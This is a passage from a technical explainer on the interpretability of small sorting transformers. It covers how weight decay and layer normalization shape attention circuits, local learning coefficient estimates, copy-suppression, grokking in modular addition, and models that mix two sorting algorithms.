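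Some of the drop in symmetry may come from row offsets in the QK tables. An offset doesn't change where a head attends, so it doesn't affect the loss. Weight decay shrinks the weights that produce it, but without weight decay there is little to remove it. Part of the difference between 1.75 and 0.8 could therefore reflect these offsets. Plotting the QK tables with each row shifted to a common maximum, as Qi and Zhong did, would separate the offsets from noise that affects the model's behaviour, but Urdshals and Urdshals report no such correction. Their measures also treat the QK and OV tables as independent, which they acknowledge is wrong, so stray entries that cancel each other out across the two tables both count as disorder.

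Comparisons between models with and without layer normalization have another weakness, because the QK table leaves out the rescaling that layer normalization applies before the attention head. In models with layer normalization, the attention may be more or less regular than the table. The effect of weight decay is easier to trust, because one can compare models that all have layer normalization or all lack it.

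The small number of training runs is another reason for caution. Urdshals and Urdshals trained the standard model from three random starting points and found that the number of regions into which the heads split the vocabulary varied by at most one. The repeated runs they report for other datasets also all use weight decay and layer normalization, so each of the other three rows in the table appears to rest on a single run. The choice of starting point is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 1.75 and 0.35, but it could explain the near-perfect additivity of the two effects. They also tried only one strength of weight decay. The models trained without weight decay were still under some pressure towards simple solutions because, as they point out, the Adam optimizer has some regularization of its own.

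### A regular table that does not sort

The model trained with weight decay but without layer normalization also had tables that looked orderly at a stage when it could not sort. Between steps 71 and 348, its circuit rank fell dramatically, and its heatmaps took on a very regular shape that Urdshals and Urdshals liken to a dipole, with two lobes of opposite sign. The tables looked much less noisy than random ones, and less noisy than the model's tables at the end of training. Its accuracy at this stage was about 20 percent.

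A small invented OV table shows why a pattern like this is of little use for sorting. Multiply the row $(-3,-1,1,3)$ by each of its own entries in turn:

| Attended token | logit of 1 | logit of 2 | logit of 3 | logit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |

Small numbers raise the logits of small numbers and large numbers raise those of large ones, which looks like a sensible start. But every row is a multiple of the same row, and so is any weighted sum of the rows. However the head distributes its attention, the highest logit from this table belongs to 1 or to 4, and never to 2 or 3. Sorting requires a model to tell each number from its neighbours, and a table built from one pattern can only tell low from high. The table has rank 1, the lowest rank possible for a table that does anything, and a person looking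 at it would call it clean. It has no special order along the diagonal, however. Each inner entry departs from the average of its neighbours by 4 both along the diagonal direction and across it, so the numerator of the translational symmetry score is 0. (The score itself is undefined here, because the average entry is also 0.)

The 20 percent figure is also close to the accuracy of a model that ignores the unsorted list and always answers with the number one above the current one, or with 0 at SEP. On random lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50, each such answer is correct with probability 10/51, or 19.6 percent. No strategy that uses only the sorted part of the input does better, because the number directly above the current one is always the most likely to come next. If the reported 20 percent refers to single outputs, the model with the tidy tables did about as well as this guessing strategy.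 Urdshals and Urdshals do not make this argument, and a poor sorter could reach the same score by other means. Still, the direct path from the current token to the output could produce these guesses without the heads.

The pattern began to break up only between steps 18,298 and 27,194, when stripes parallel to the diagonal formed in the OV tables. The loss then fell steeply and the symmetry score rose considerably, reaching its peak of 1.25 in the later stage, when the model sorted most lists or most numbers correctly. Circuit rank, which had fallen sharply at the beginning, rose very slightly. Rank was therefore a poor sign of progress here, because most of its change came before the model could sort.

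The model with neither weight decay nor layer normalization passed through a very similar two-lobed stage around step 45. By step 391 its circuits could sort but still showed traces of the two lobes, which later gave way to patterns like those of the standard model. So weight decay does not cause the two lobes, but the models differ in how long the lobes last. Urdshals and Urdshals speculate that weight decay pushes the circuits into simple low-rank patterns when they should be learning to sort.

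### How weight decay lowers the rank

Some theory supports their guess. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) starts from the fact that attention multiplies weight matrices in pairs, $W_QW_K^T$ and $W_VW_O$, while weight decay acts on each matrix separately.

To see the main idea with single numbers, suppose the model uses a product $w = ab$ with $w>0$, and training adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. For a given $w$, the penalty is smallest when $a=b=\sqrt{w}$, where it equals $\lambda w$. The gradient of this minimum penalty with respect to $w$ is $\lambda$, however small $w$ gets. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ on the product itself would have a gradient of $\lambda w$, which shrinks as $w$ does. Penalizing the factors therefore drives small products that contribute little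 to the task to zero, while a direct penalty would only make them smaller.

For matrices, the role of $w$ falls to the singular values. Any matrix is a sum of single patterns like the one in the two-lobed table, each with a strength $s_i$, and these strengths are its singular values. Their sum is the nuclear norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$. For any two factors $A$ and $B$,

$$\|AB^T\|_* = \sum_i s_i \le \tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\big),$$

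where $\|A\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The two sides are equal when the factors are balanced, meaning $A^TA=B^TB$. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this balance holds wherever the penalized loss has a minimum. Training with a penalty on the factors thus settles at the same local minima as training with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the nuclear norm of the product, among the products that factors of that size can form.

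They also show that the match can develop before training ends. In an idealized version of gradient descent with very small steps, the imbalance $A^TA-B^TB$ shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}$, where $t$ is training time and $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. This holds for any loss, because the loss terms cancel out of the equation for the imbalance.

They work out one case completely, a network with two linear layers trained on a squared error. If the data contain a pattern of strength $s$, the trained product has that pattern with strength $s-\lambda$ when $s$ is larger than $\lambda$, and does not have it at all otherwise. A single matrix in place of the product would keep every pattern at strength $s/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.4$ and five patterns in the data, the results are:

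| Strength in the data | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Single matrix | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The product loses its two weakest patterns and drops from rank 5 to rank 3, while the single matrix keeps all five.

Low rank and order along the diagonal are separate properties, but pressure toward low rank would make a sorting table tidier by removing random scatter, which consists of many weak patterns. Independent errors of typical size 0.1 in a 52-by-52 table contain no pattern stronger than about 1.4, whereas a copying diagonal of 10 consists entirely of patterns of strength 10. A cutoff between these values removes the scatter and keeps the diagonal, slightly reduced. Every model starts from random weights, so its tables are initially full of scatter, and where the loss depends only weakly on them,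 little else would remove it. The constant circuit rank in both runs without weight decay agrees with this explanation but is weak support for it. Matrix rank counts every pattern above rounding error, so a table could have nearly all its strength in ten patterns and still have rank 48.

Kobayashi and colleagues use a less brittle measure of rank, the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95 percent of their total. Of the models they tested, the most similar to a sorting model is a two-layer, attention-only transformer. It reads a sequence of paired tokens, then one of the tokens again, and must recall that token's partner. When they varied weight decay only in the attention layers, the rank fell steadily as the decay got stronger. The same happened in a language model with 125 million parameters and in an image classifier.

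It is less certain how much weight decay lowers rank at ordinary settings. Kobayashi and colleagues found a noticeable drop at the common setting of 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) repeats the measurement in a more modern setup and confirms that more weight decay means lower rank, but finds that 0.1 leaves the attention matrices close to full rank. Weight decay of 1.0 reduced the rank of the query-key product by about half. These results can't be applied directly to the sorting models, which used 0.005, because the effect also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the gradient of the loss.

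The nuclear norm does not seem to explain why the heads divide up the numbers. Suppose two heads each copy 50 numbers with strength 5, or each copy a different 25 with strength 10. The nuclear norm computed directly from the OV tables totals 500 in both cases, so penalizing it would favor neither arrangement. This is consistent with heads dividing the vocabulary even without weight decay, but it does not explain the sharper division that Urdshals and Urdshals saw with weight decay.

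### Why weight decay may need layer normalization

The theory makes it plausible that weight decay keeps a sorting model in a low-rank state, but the timing in the run without layer normalization is a problem for this explanation. With the common "decoupled" form of weight decay, each weight in the sorting models shrinks by five millionths of its value per step. Over 348 steps, that is less than 0.2 percent, far too little to make dozens of patterns vanish. At this rate, the imbalance between two factors would take 100,000 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$, longer than the run took to reach its final loss.

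An older form of weight decay, which adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales it, could shrink weights much faster. When the gradient from the loss is smaller than the decay term, Adam scales their sum up to a step of roughly the learning rate, here 0.001. A weight of 0.1 that hardly affects the loss would then reach zero in about 100 steps, which is consistent with a collapse between steps 71 and 348. Urdshals and Urdshals call their optimizer Adam but cite the paper that introduced the decoupled form, so it is unclear which form they used. The speed of the collapse suggests the older one. If so, their runs with and without weight decay show the effect of considerably stronger decay than the setting of 0.005 suggests.

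Urdshals and Urdshals write that they do not understand why the model without layer normalization does worse with weight decay than without it. One possible reason is that the model multiplies several matrices together. Without layer normalization, an attention score contains the embedding twice, along with $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so if all the weights shrink by half, the score falls to a sixteenth. With layer normalization before the head, the overall size of the embedding cancels out, and the score falls only to a quarter. The OV path is also sensitive to shrinking weights, because it multiplies the embedding, $W_V$, $W_O$ and the unembedding. The loss gradient on each factor gets smaller as the other factors shrink, so a circuit that has shrunk grows back slowly.

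Weight decay also favors low rank more strongly when more matrices are multiplied together. Kobayashi and colleagues extend their result to products of $L$ matrices, for which weight decay penalizes the sum of $s_i^{2/L}$ instead of the sum of the $s_i$. With two matrices, one pattern of strength 4 has the same penalty as four patterns of strength 1. With four matrices, the penalty is the sum of the square roots, so it is 2 for the single pattern and still 4 for the four patterns. This favors a model that keeps one coarse pattern separating low numbers from high ones and drops the many finer patterns it would need to separate 12 from 13.

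The extension is a result about chains of linear layers, and a sorting model differs from such a chain because it has a softmax and uses one embedding for both tables of both heads. The account also has to explain why the model left the two-lobed stage after about 18,000 steps and sorted fairly well from then on. Training a model with less weight decay and no layer normalization would test the account directly. If weight decay causes the delay, the two-lobed stage should get shorter as weight decay approaches zero, down to the few hundred steps it lasted in the model trained without weight decay.

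## How circuits change after accuracy reaches 100 percent

Sorting models with layer normalization learn to sort within the first few hundred training steps, but their circuits keep changing long afterwards. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a single-head version of their standard model, and it reached 100 percent accuracy around step 100. By then it had processed about 51,000 lists, a third of the training set, without repeating any.

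The model's tables changed again around step 1,000. The circuit rank fell, and regular stripes replaced the irregular scatter beside the diagonal of the OV table. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent throughout, while the loss fell a little further. The translational symmetry score kept rising for most of the training run, even after the other measures had levelled off.

A measure called the local learning coefficient (LLC) also fell slightly during this change. Urdshals and Urdshals used it to track their models through training because they could compute it without knowing which algorithm a model uses.

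### The local learning coefficient

The LLC measures how complex a solution is by how much room there is around it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, this volume shrinks as

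$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive whole number. When $m$ is 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. A low LLC means that a lot of room remains even at a very strict tolerance.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weight settings with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so the LLC is 1. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, the LLC is only 1/4. This loss is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is shaped like a cross. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the area of the disc but shrinks that of the cross by only about 16 percent.

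If moving a model's $d$ weights in any direction raises the loss quadratically, the LLC is $d/2$. For the standard sorting model, which has about 49,000 weights, that would be roughly 24,000. Directions that leave the loss unchanged lower the LLC. Adding a constant to a row of the QK table is a move in one such direction. It can distort the symmetry score but in theory does not change the LLC.

Nobody can measure a volume in 49,000 dimensions directly, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

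$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\,\text{average of } L(w) - L(w^*)\,\big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}.$$

A short calculation connects this to the volume formula. If the volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the amount of room at exactly $\epsilon$ above the minimum is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler visits weights there with a frequency proportional to $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$, leaving aside the pull towards $w^*$. The average excess loss is then

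$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \epsilon\cdot\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. For the sorting models with layer normalization, $n$ is 512 and $n\beta$ is about 82, so an average excess loss of 1 would correspond to an LLC of 82. For the standard model, Urdshals and Urdshals ran four such random walks, each with 30,000 warm-up steps and 30,000 recorded ones.

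### Why the ordering is more reliable than the value

The definition requires a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is never exactly at one. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. If the pull towards $w^*$ is too weak, the sampler wanders into neighbouring solutions, and if it is too strong, the sampler explores too little. Urdshals and Urdshals scanned the settings for a range where the estimate hardly changed, and concede that this method is inexact.

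Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on networks that only multiply matrices, for which theorists know the exact value, and found close agreement for models with up to 100 million parameters. They had no exact value for an image classifier, so they only compared versions that differed in one training setting. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) likewise uses the estimates to rank solutions, and warns that a badly chosen step size can move the sampler to a different solution with lower loss.

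*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports similar problems. Sampler settings carried over from another model gave an LLC estimate of 157 ± 57. An estimate restricted to a single inactive unit came out negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Such errors matter less when comparing checkpoints from one training run, because the same settings should distort neighbouring checkpoints in similar ways. A fall in the estimate between neighbouring checkpoints can therefore be informative even if both estimates are inaccurate.

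A low LLC also does not guarantee a mechanism that people can read. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight $w$ that blends a simple function $f_1$ with a random lookup table $f_2$:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x).$$

The model computes the simple function at $w=1$, where the LLC is 1/2, and the messy lookup table at $w=0$, where the LLC is 1/16. The lookup table has the lower LLC because $w^8$ barely changes near zero. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave better. Still, anyone checking whether a circuit has become cleaner has to look at its tables as well as its LLC.

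### Two heads divide the numbers

The standard two-head model goes through three stages. During the first hundred steps, which Urdshals and Urdshals call initial learning, its loss falls steeply, its LLC rises, and a diagonal begins to form in the OV tables. In the second stage, the heads overlap. The diagonals are clear, but both heads copy many of the same numbers, and the loss, LLC and circuit rank stay roughly constant.

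From about step 1,000, the heads divide the numbers between them. Each head's OV diagonal becomes strong in some unbroken ranges of numbers and fades in the ranges the other head now handles, and the QK tables develop matching blocks. This is the vocabulary-splitting that McDougall found in his finished model. The circuit rank and the LLC both fall during this stage.

The boundaries between these stages are partly a matter of judgement. Urdshals and Urdshals placed them by looking at both the heatmaps and the curves, and note that a rule based only on the curves' peaks and troughs would not have separated the overlapping stage from the others.

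They interpret vocabulary-splitting as a simplification, since each head ends up with fewer numbers to handle. The LLC of the two-head model did fall as the heads split the vocabulary, but it also fell a little in the one-head model, where no such split is possible. Some of the fall in the two-head model may therefore come from other changes, such as the loss of weak patterns in the tables.

Urdshals and Urdshals also see a natural preference for simple solutions, because the heads specialize and the LLC falls even without weight decay. A more ordinary explanation is that training reduces the loss whether or not the result is simpler, and the loss on lists like those in training falls as the heads divide the numbers among themselves. The loss does not fall at this stage on lists whose numbers are closer together than in the training data, so the new arrangement is better suited to the training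 lists in particular.

The LLC does not reflect every reorganisation either. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a model with the vocabulary enlarged to 202 tokens. By step 2,420, its heads had divided the numbers between them, much as in the standard model. Later the QK tables developed a pattern of squares, and the OV diagonal of one head became positive across the whole vocabulary. The loss and circuit rank fell slightly, but the LLC did not. The researchers think the model had reached a qualitatively different solution.

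### A head that opposes copying

Two heads can also settle into a different arrangement. Urdshals and Urdshals removed many of the lists with wide gaps from the training data, which reduced the average gap between neighbouring numbers from 4.7 to 2.2. A model trained on the remaining lists first divided the numbers between its heads, but the ranges of one head kept shrinking. Eventually that head's OV diagonal turned negative for every number, while the other head copied every number. By then, the two heads had similar QK tables.

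This arrangement is called copy-suppression. One head raises the logit of a number it attends to, and the other lowers it. If both heads distribute their attention identically, and the copying head adds 12 per unit of attention while the suppressing head subtracts 2, the net effect is the same as that of a single head that adds 10. It isn't obvious what the model gains from the second head.

To find out, Urdshals and Urdshals ablated each head in turn by replacing its output with its average over the dataset. Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly. It also raised the Shannon entropy of the output probabilities,

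$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it concentrates on one. Suppose that the intact model gives the correct number a probability of 99 percent and one rival 1 percent, and that ablation changes this to 98 and 2 percent. The answer stays the same, but the loss doubles from about 0.01 to 0.02 and the entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.098. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that the suppressing head makes the model slightly more confident, so keeping it gives a lower loss than switching it off.

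They do not trace how a negative diagonal achieves this. If both heads attend mostly to the correct number, the suppressing head's diagonal lowers the logit that should be highest. Entries beside the diagonal might more than offset this reduction. The final layer normalization could also contribute, because it rescales what remains after one head partly cancels the other's output. Ablating the diagonal and off-diagonal entries separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

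McDougall and other researchers first described copy-suppression in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found evidence that it reduces overconfidence. In the sorting model, it makes the model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the difference comes from accuracy. A language model often predicts the wrong word, so lower confidence can reduce its loss, whereas higher confidence reduces the loss of a model that always sorts correctly. The architectures also differ. GPT-2's suppressing heads are in later layers and can respond to what an earlier head has copied, but the heads of a one-layer model work in parallel and cannot use each other's output.

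The change from vocabulary-splitting to copy-suppression seems to go only one way. The standard vocabulary-splitting model switched to copy-suppression after further training on the lists with small gaps, but the copy-suppressing model kept its circuits after further training on the standard lists. So models can finish training on the same lists with different internal solutions, depending on what they learned before.

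One reason they give is that copy-suppression has a considerably lower LLC, and training does not easily leave a broad region of low loss. The LLC comparison is less reliable than one within a single run, because they estimated the two LLCs on different lists and with different sampler settings. Their other reason is that a head can gradually lose its ranges until it covers none, while they see no equally smooth path back.

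### Later changes in models with more heads

Models with three and four heads trained on the standard lists combine both arrangements. In the three-head model, the heads first divided the numbers among themselves, with the third covering only a small range. Around step 5,859, the third head's OV diagonal turned negative, and it began to suppress what the other two copied. The loss on lists with small gaps fell at that point, but the loss on standard lists, the LLC and the circuit rank showed no change.

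The four-head model learned to sort by about step 133, and one of its heads later switched to copy-suppression. After about 87,000 steps, heads 3 and 4 were copying similar ranges of numbers. At around step 150,000, head 3 expanded to attend to and copy the whole vocabulary. It then seemed to do most of the sorting, while heads 1 and 4 made small adjustments. The LLC dropped only slightly during this last change. By then the model had gone through its training lists about 500 times, and its circuits were still changing even though its performance had long been stable.

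### The gaps in the training lists

The training lists strongly influence which arrangement a two-head model learns. To vary how much the gaps differ without changing their average much, Urdshals and Urdshals built lists from gaps drawn at random from a fixed range, such as 2 to 8. They discarded any list that didn't fit within 0 to 50 and shifted each of the rest by a random amount. The models below all have layer normalization and weight decay.

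| Allowed gaps | Mean gap | Variance of the gaps | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 to 2–11 | 4.8–5.1 | 3.9–6.8 | one-head sorting |
| 2–12 to 2–19 | 5.1–5.2 | 7.6–10.5 | copy-suppression |
| 2–21 to 2–27 | 5.2 | 10.8–11.0 | vocabulary-splitting |

In one-head sorting, one of the two heads has table entries orders of magnitude smaller than the other's, so it is effectively switched off. The proposed explanation is that a head keeps its weights only if it lowers the loss enough to offset weight decay. When the gaps vary little, a second head does not, and its weights shrink. When the gaps vary somewhat more, a small second head remains as a correction to the first. A head needs larger weights to dominate its own range of numbers, and their benefit outweighs the added weight decay only when the lists are varied enough.

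The relative size of the weaker head's weights supports this account. It falls into separate ranges for the three arrangements, even though the researchers classified the models by their circuits, without looking at the weights. They expect the thresholds to change with the strength of weight decay but did not test this. For some datasets, models with different random starting points developed different arrangements, and the table shows the most common one.

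The result depends on more than the variance of the gaps. A variance of 3.9 led to one-head sorting when the mean gap was 4.8, but to vocabulary-splitting when it was 2.7. Lists of ten numbers with a mean gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 produced copy-suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with the same mean and a variance of 2.3 produced one-head sorting. List length or the exact shape of the gap distribution must therefore matter in addition to the mean and variance.

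The table shows how the training lists shape the circuits, but it does not establish that all the models sort equally well. Urdshals and Urdshals describe their model as having 100 percent accuracy but do not list the accuracy of each run.

### Cleanup in modular addition

Researchers have studied changes after perfect accuracy most closely in modular addition, where a model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training. Unlike the sorting models, this transformer has an MLP layer.

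The model quickly got every training pair right but did badly on pairs outside the training data. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. This delayed success on unseen inputs is called grokking.

The model represents each number by waves. A wave of frequency $k$ goes through $k$ full cycles over the numbers 0 to 112, and the embedding stores the sine and cosine of a few such waves at each number. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six have a sizeable presence in the embedding, and the rest of the model mainly uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP layers combine the waves for $a$ and $b$ into waves for $a+b$, and the logit of a possible answer $c$ is approximately

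$$\ell_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big).$$

At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1 and the waves reinforce one another. Elsewhere they partly cancel. With all the $\alpha_k$ set to 1, the correct answer has a logit of 5.0, and the next four numbers have logits of −2.0, 0.0, 1.1 and −2.3. These values seem to have little order when read one by one, but five frequencies describe them exactly. Weights that mix such waves can look like noise in a table arranged by token even when they follow a short rule. A Fourier transform reveals the rule by splitting the pattern into its component waves.

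Nanda and colleagues tested the rule by removing parts of the model's output. When they kept only the components of the logits that belong to the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the small components outside the rule were slightly harmful. When they removed the ten directions that carry these waves from the MLP layer to the logits, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

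The same kind of test showed how the circuit developed. The model memorized the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although the training and test losses stayed flat. Then, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution, and test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup. According to the summary of their finding in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), "noise" from the memorized algorithm had held back the general one until then.

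The LLC behaves much as it does in sorting when small networks without attention learn modular addition. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied these networks in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. According to the theory behind the LLC, as the amount of data grows, solutions with a lower LLC are favoured over others with similar loss. Cullen and colleagues caution that this does not determine when a particular training run will make the move.

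Features can change while the training loss stays almost constant. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31. In all 20 runs, over a period chosen in advance, the networks answered every training pair correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Meanwhile, accuracy on pairs not used in training rose from zero to above 90 percent. The share of hidden-layer activity that depended only on the sum $a+b$ rose from about 2 to 12 percent. The optimizer takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, which helps explain why the weights kept moving.

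Modular addition differs from sorting mainly in that cleanup eventually improves accuracy on unseen inputs. A sorting model has the same loss on new lists as on training lists, so once its accuracy reaches 100 percent, reorganisation can't improve its accuracy on new lists of the same kind. The disorder may also have a different origin. In modular addition, much of it is left over from memorized answers and produces wrong results on new pairs, while the scatter in a sorting model's tables can stay within the margins and cause no errors.

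The amount of data per table entry probably explains much of this. The training lists contain 1.35 million pairs of neighbouring numbers, spread unevenly over only 1,275 possible combinations of a smaller and a larger number. A sorting model therefore reuses the same few table entries across thousands of lists, so what it learns from one list carries over to others. In modular addition, by contrast, a model can store the answer to each of its 3,800 or so training pairs without learning anything about the rest. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay between training and test performance disappeared when they gave their networks enough data.

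## Models that use several algorithms at once

Sorting gets harder when numbers can repeat, and Qi and Zhong found a model that seemed to handle repeats with parts of two algorithms. Their models have one layer, one attention head and about 15,000 parameters. The model trained without repeats uses attend-and-copy, which fails when the next number equals the current one.

Counting can fix this method's handling of repeated numbers. Suppose a model has just output $t$ and still has $r$ places to fill. If the list contains $r$ numbers greater than $t$, the model has already output every copy of $t$ and should output the next larger number. If the list contains fewer, the model should output $t$ again. For the list 8, 8, 9, two places remain after the first 8 but only one number is greater, so the model should repeat the 8. After the second 8, one place remains and one number is greater, so the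 model should output 9.

### Finding an element by its position

Qi and Zhong also found an algorithm that handles repeats without looking at the previous output. To find the element at position $k$ of the sorted list, counting from 0, it gives every possible output $x$ the score

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\,a_i - x) + (k+0.5)\,x,$$

where the $a_i$ are the numbers in the list, and outputs the $x$ with the highest score. For the list 3, 10 the scores are:

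| $x$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the list | 0 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −7 | −9 |
| $f_0(x)$ | 1 | **1.5** | 1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| $f_1(x)$ | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 | **8** | 7.5 |

The highest value of $f_0$ is at 3 and the highest value of $f_1$ is at 10, as they should be.

Going from $x$ to $x+1$ lowers the formula's sum by 1 for every number in the list that is at most $x$, and raises the other term by $k+0.5$. The score therefore rises as long as no more than $k$ numbers are at most $x$, and falls once there are $k+1$ of them, so it peaks at the element in position $k$. A number that occurs twice counts twice, so the formula also works for lists with repeats. The extra 0.5 prevents ties, but it also means that the correct answer may score only 0.5 higher than its neighbour.

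An attention head can compute this score because the formula is a sum over the list and a head adds up rows of its OV table. These are ideal rows for the numbers 1 to 5, together with a token that marks the start of the input:

| Attended token | logit of 1 | logit of 2 | logit of 3 | logit of 4 | logit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
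| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

For position 1 of the list 2, 2, 4, the head gives each number the same attention and the start token 1.5 times as much. Up to a common factor, which does not affect the answer, the logits are 1.5, 3, 2.5, 2 and 0.5, so the output is 2. For position 2, the start token gets 2.5 times as much attention as each number, so the logits are 2.5, 5, 5.5, 6 and 5.5, again up to a common factor, and the output is 4.

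Qi and Zhong found this pattern in a model with bidirectional attention. Such a model can attend to the whole list from every position, and it outputs the $k$th element of the sorted list at position $k$ without receiving its own outputs as input. Its OV rows were roughly piecewise linear, each peaking at its own number, which is the shape in the table above plus a common tilt. At nearly every position, the head attended about equally to the numbers 0 to 8. Attention to the start token, relative to the numbers, rose almost linearly with position.

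There were two exceptions. The head attended less to 9 than to the other numbers, which is harmless because the largest number's row adds nothing, like the row for 5 in the table. At the first position of the sorted list, the head instead attended more to smaller numbers. So a second rule appears even in this model, which had a loss of only 0.0003 and made no mistakes in initial testing.

Both tables would look wrong by the standard of attend-and-copy, because the QK table barely distinguishes between the numbers and the OV table has large entries far from the diagonal.

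### One head between two methods

The model that sorted lists with repeats using ordinary causal attention, where each position can see only earlier ones, did worse than the bidirectional model. Its task should have been easier, because its lists always contained ten digits and it could use its own previous outputs. Its loss was about fifty times higher, and it correctly sorted 98.6 percent of random lists and 96.8 percent of a harder set. Qi and Zhong made most of the hard lists by choosing a random subset of the digits and drawing all the numbers from it, which produced many repeats.

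This model's QK table has different patterns for small and large numbers. Attention is even among 0 to 4, as the positional algorithm requires, while the pattern among 5 to 9 resembles attend-and-copy. Qi and Zhong suspect, but are not sure, that the second algorithm is the version of attend-and-copy that counts the remaining places.

The two published failures for this model fit the positional formula. On a list with six 8s and four 9s, the model output one 8 too many. At that position, 9 scores only $6.5 - 6 = 0.5$ higher than 8 under the formula. On a list with five 1s and five 9s, the model output an 8 in sixth place, although the list contains no 8. A head that simply copies what it attends to would be unlikely to make this mistake, but under the positional formula the score rises steadily from 1 to 9, so 8 has the second-highest score, again 0.5 below 9. Two examples cannot establish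 which algorithm caused the errors, but both occurred where the positional algorithm's margin is smallest.

Qi and Zhong argue that attend-and-copy is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. A causal model can start with attend-and-copy and get stuck, while a bidirectional model has no previous outputs to work from, so it has to learn the positional algorithm.

One possible explanation for the mixture is that the model began changing from one algorithm to another during training and did not finish. The attend-and-copy pattern appeared early in the QK table. The table then began to move towards even attention, with some progress in the rows for small numbers but little in the rows for large ones.

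For the second, they made the head's query the same regardless of which number the model had just output. The loss fell to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100 percent. The OV rows had the piecewise-linear shape again, with the separator now helping the start token. This improvement supports the idea that access to the previous output leads training to a worse solution. It is weaker evidence about the mixed model itself, because the restricted model appears to be newly trained, not an edited copy.

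The two algorithms also require incompatible attention scores from a single head. When the current number is 7, attend-and-copy requires all smaller numbers to have low scores, while the positional algorithm requires them to have the same scores as larger numbers. One row of a QK table cannot do both, so neither algorithm works well with a partly converted row.

Increasing the vector length from 56 to 300 raised the share of lists that the causal model sorted correctly to about 99.9 percent. Qi and Zhong then clipped the loss of individual predictions at 0.02, so that training would improve weak predictions instead of refining good ones, and found no remaining errors. They do not report whether the larger model still mixed the two algorithms. Their results link the mixture to errors in a small model but do not show that a mixture must cause errors.

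### A counting model with four mechanisms

In one transformer that counts the different symbols in a sequence, several mechanisms give perfect accuracy. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) asked entrants to find out how the model counts them. It was the May 2026 puzzle in *Mech Interp Puzzles*, the lab's monthly series inspired by McDougall's challenges. Each sequence has ten symbols drawn from the letters a to j. For example, the correct answer for five a's and five b's is 2. The model has 9,600 parameters and two attention layers with four heads each, but no MLP layers or positional embeddings. It answers at a final token placed after the sequence.

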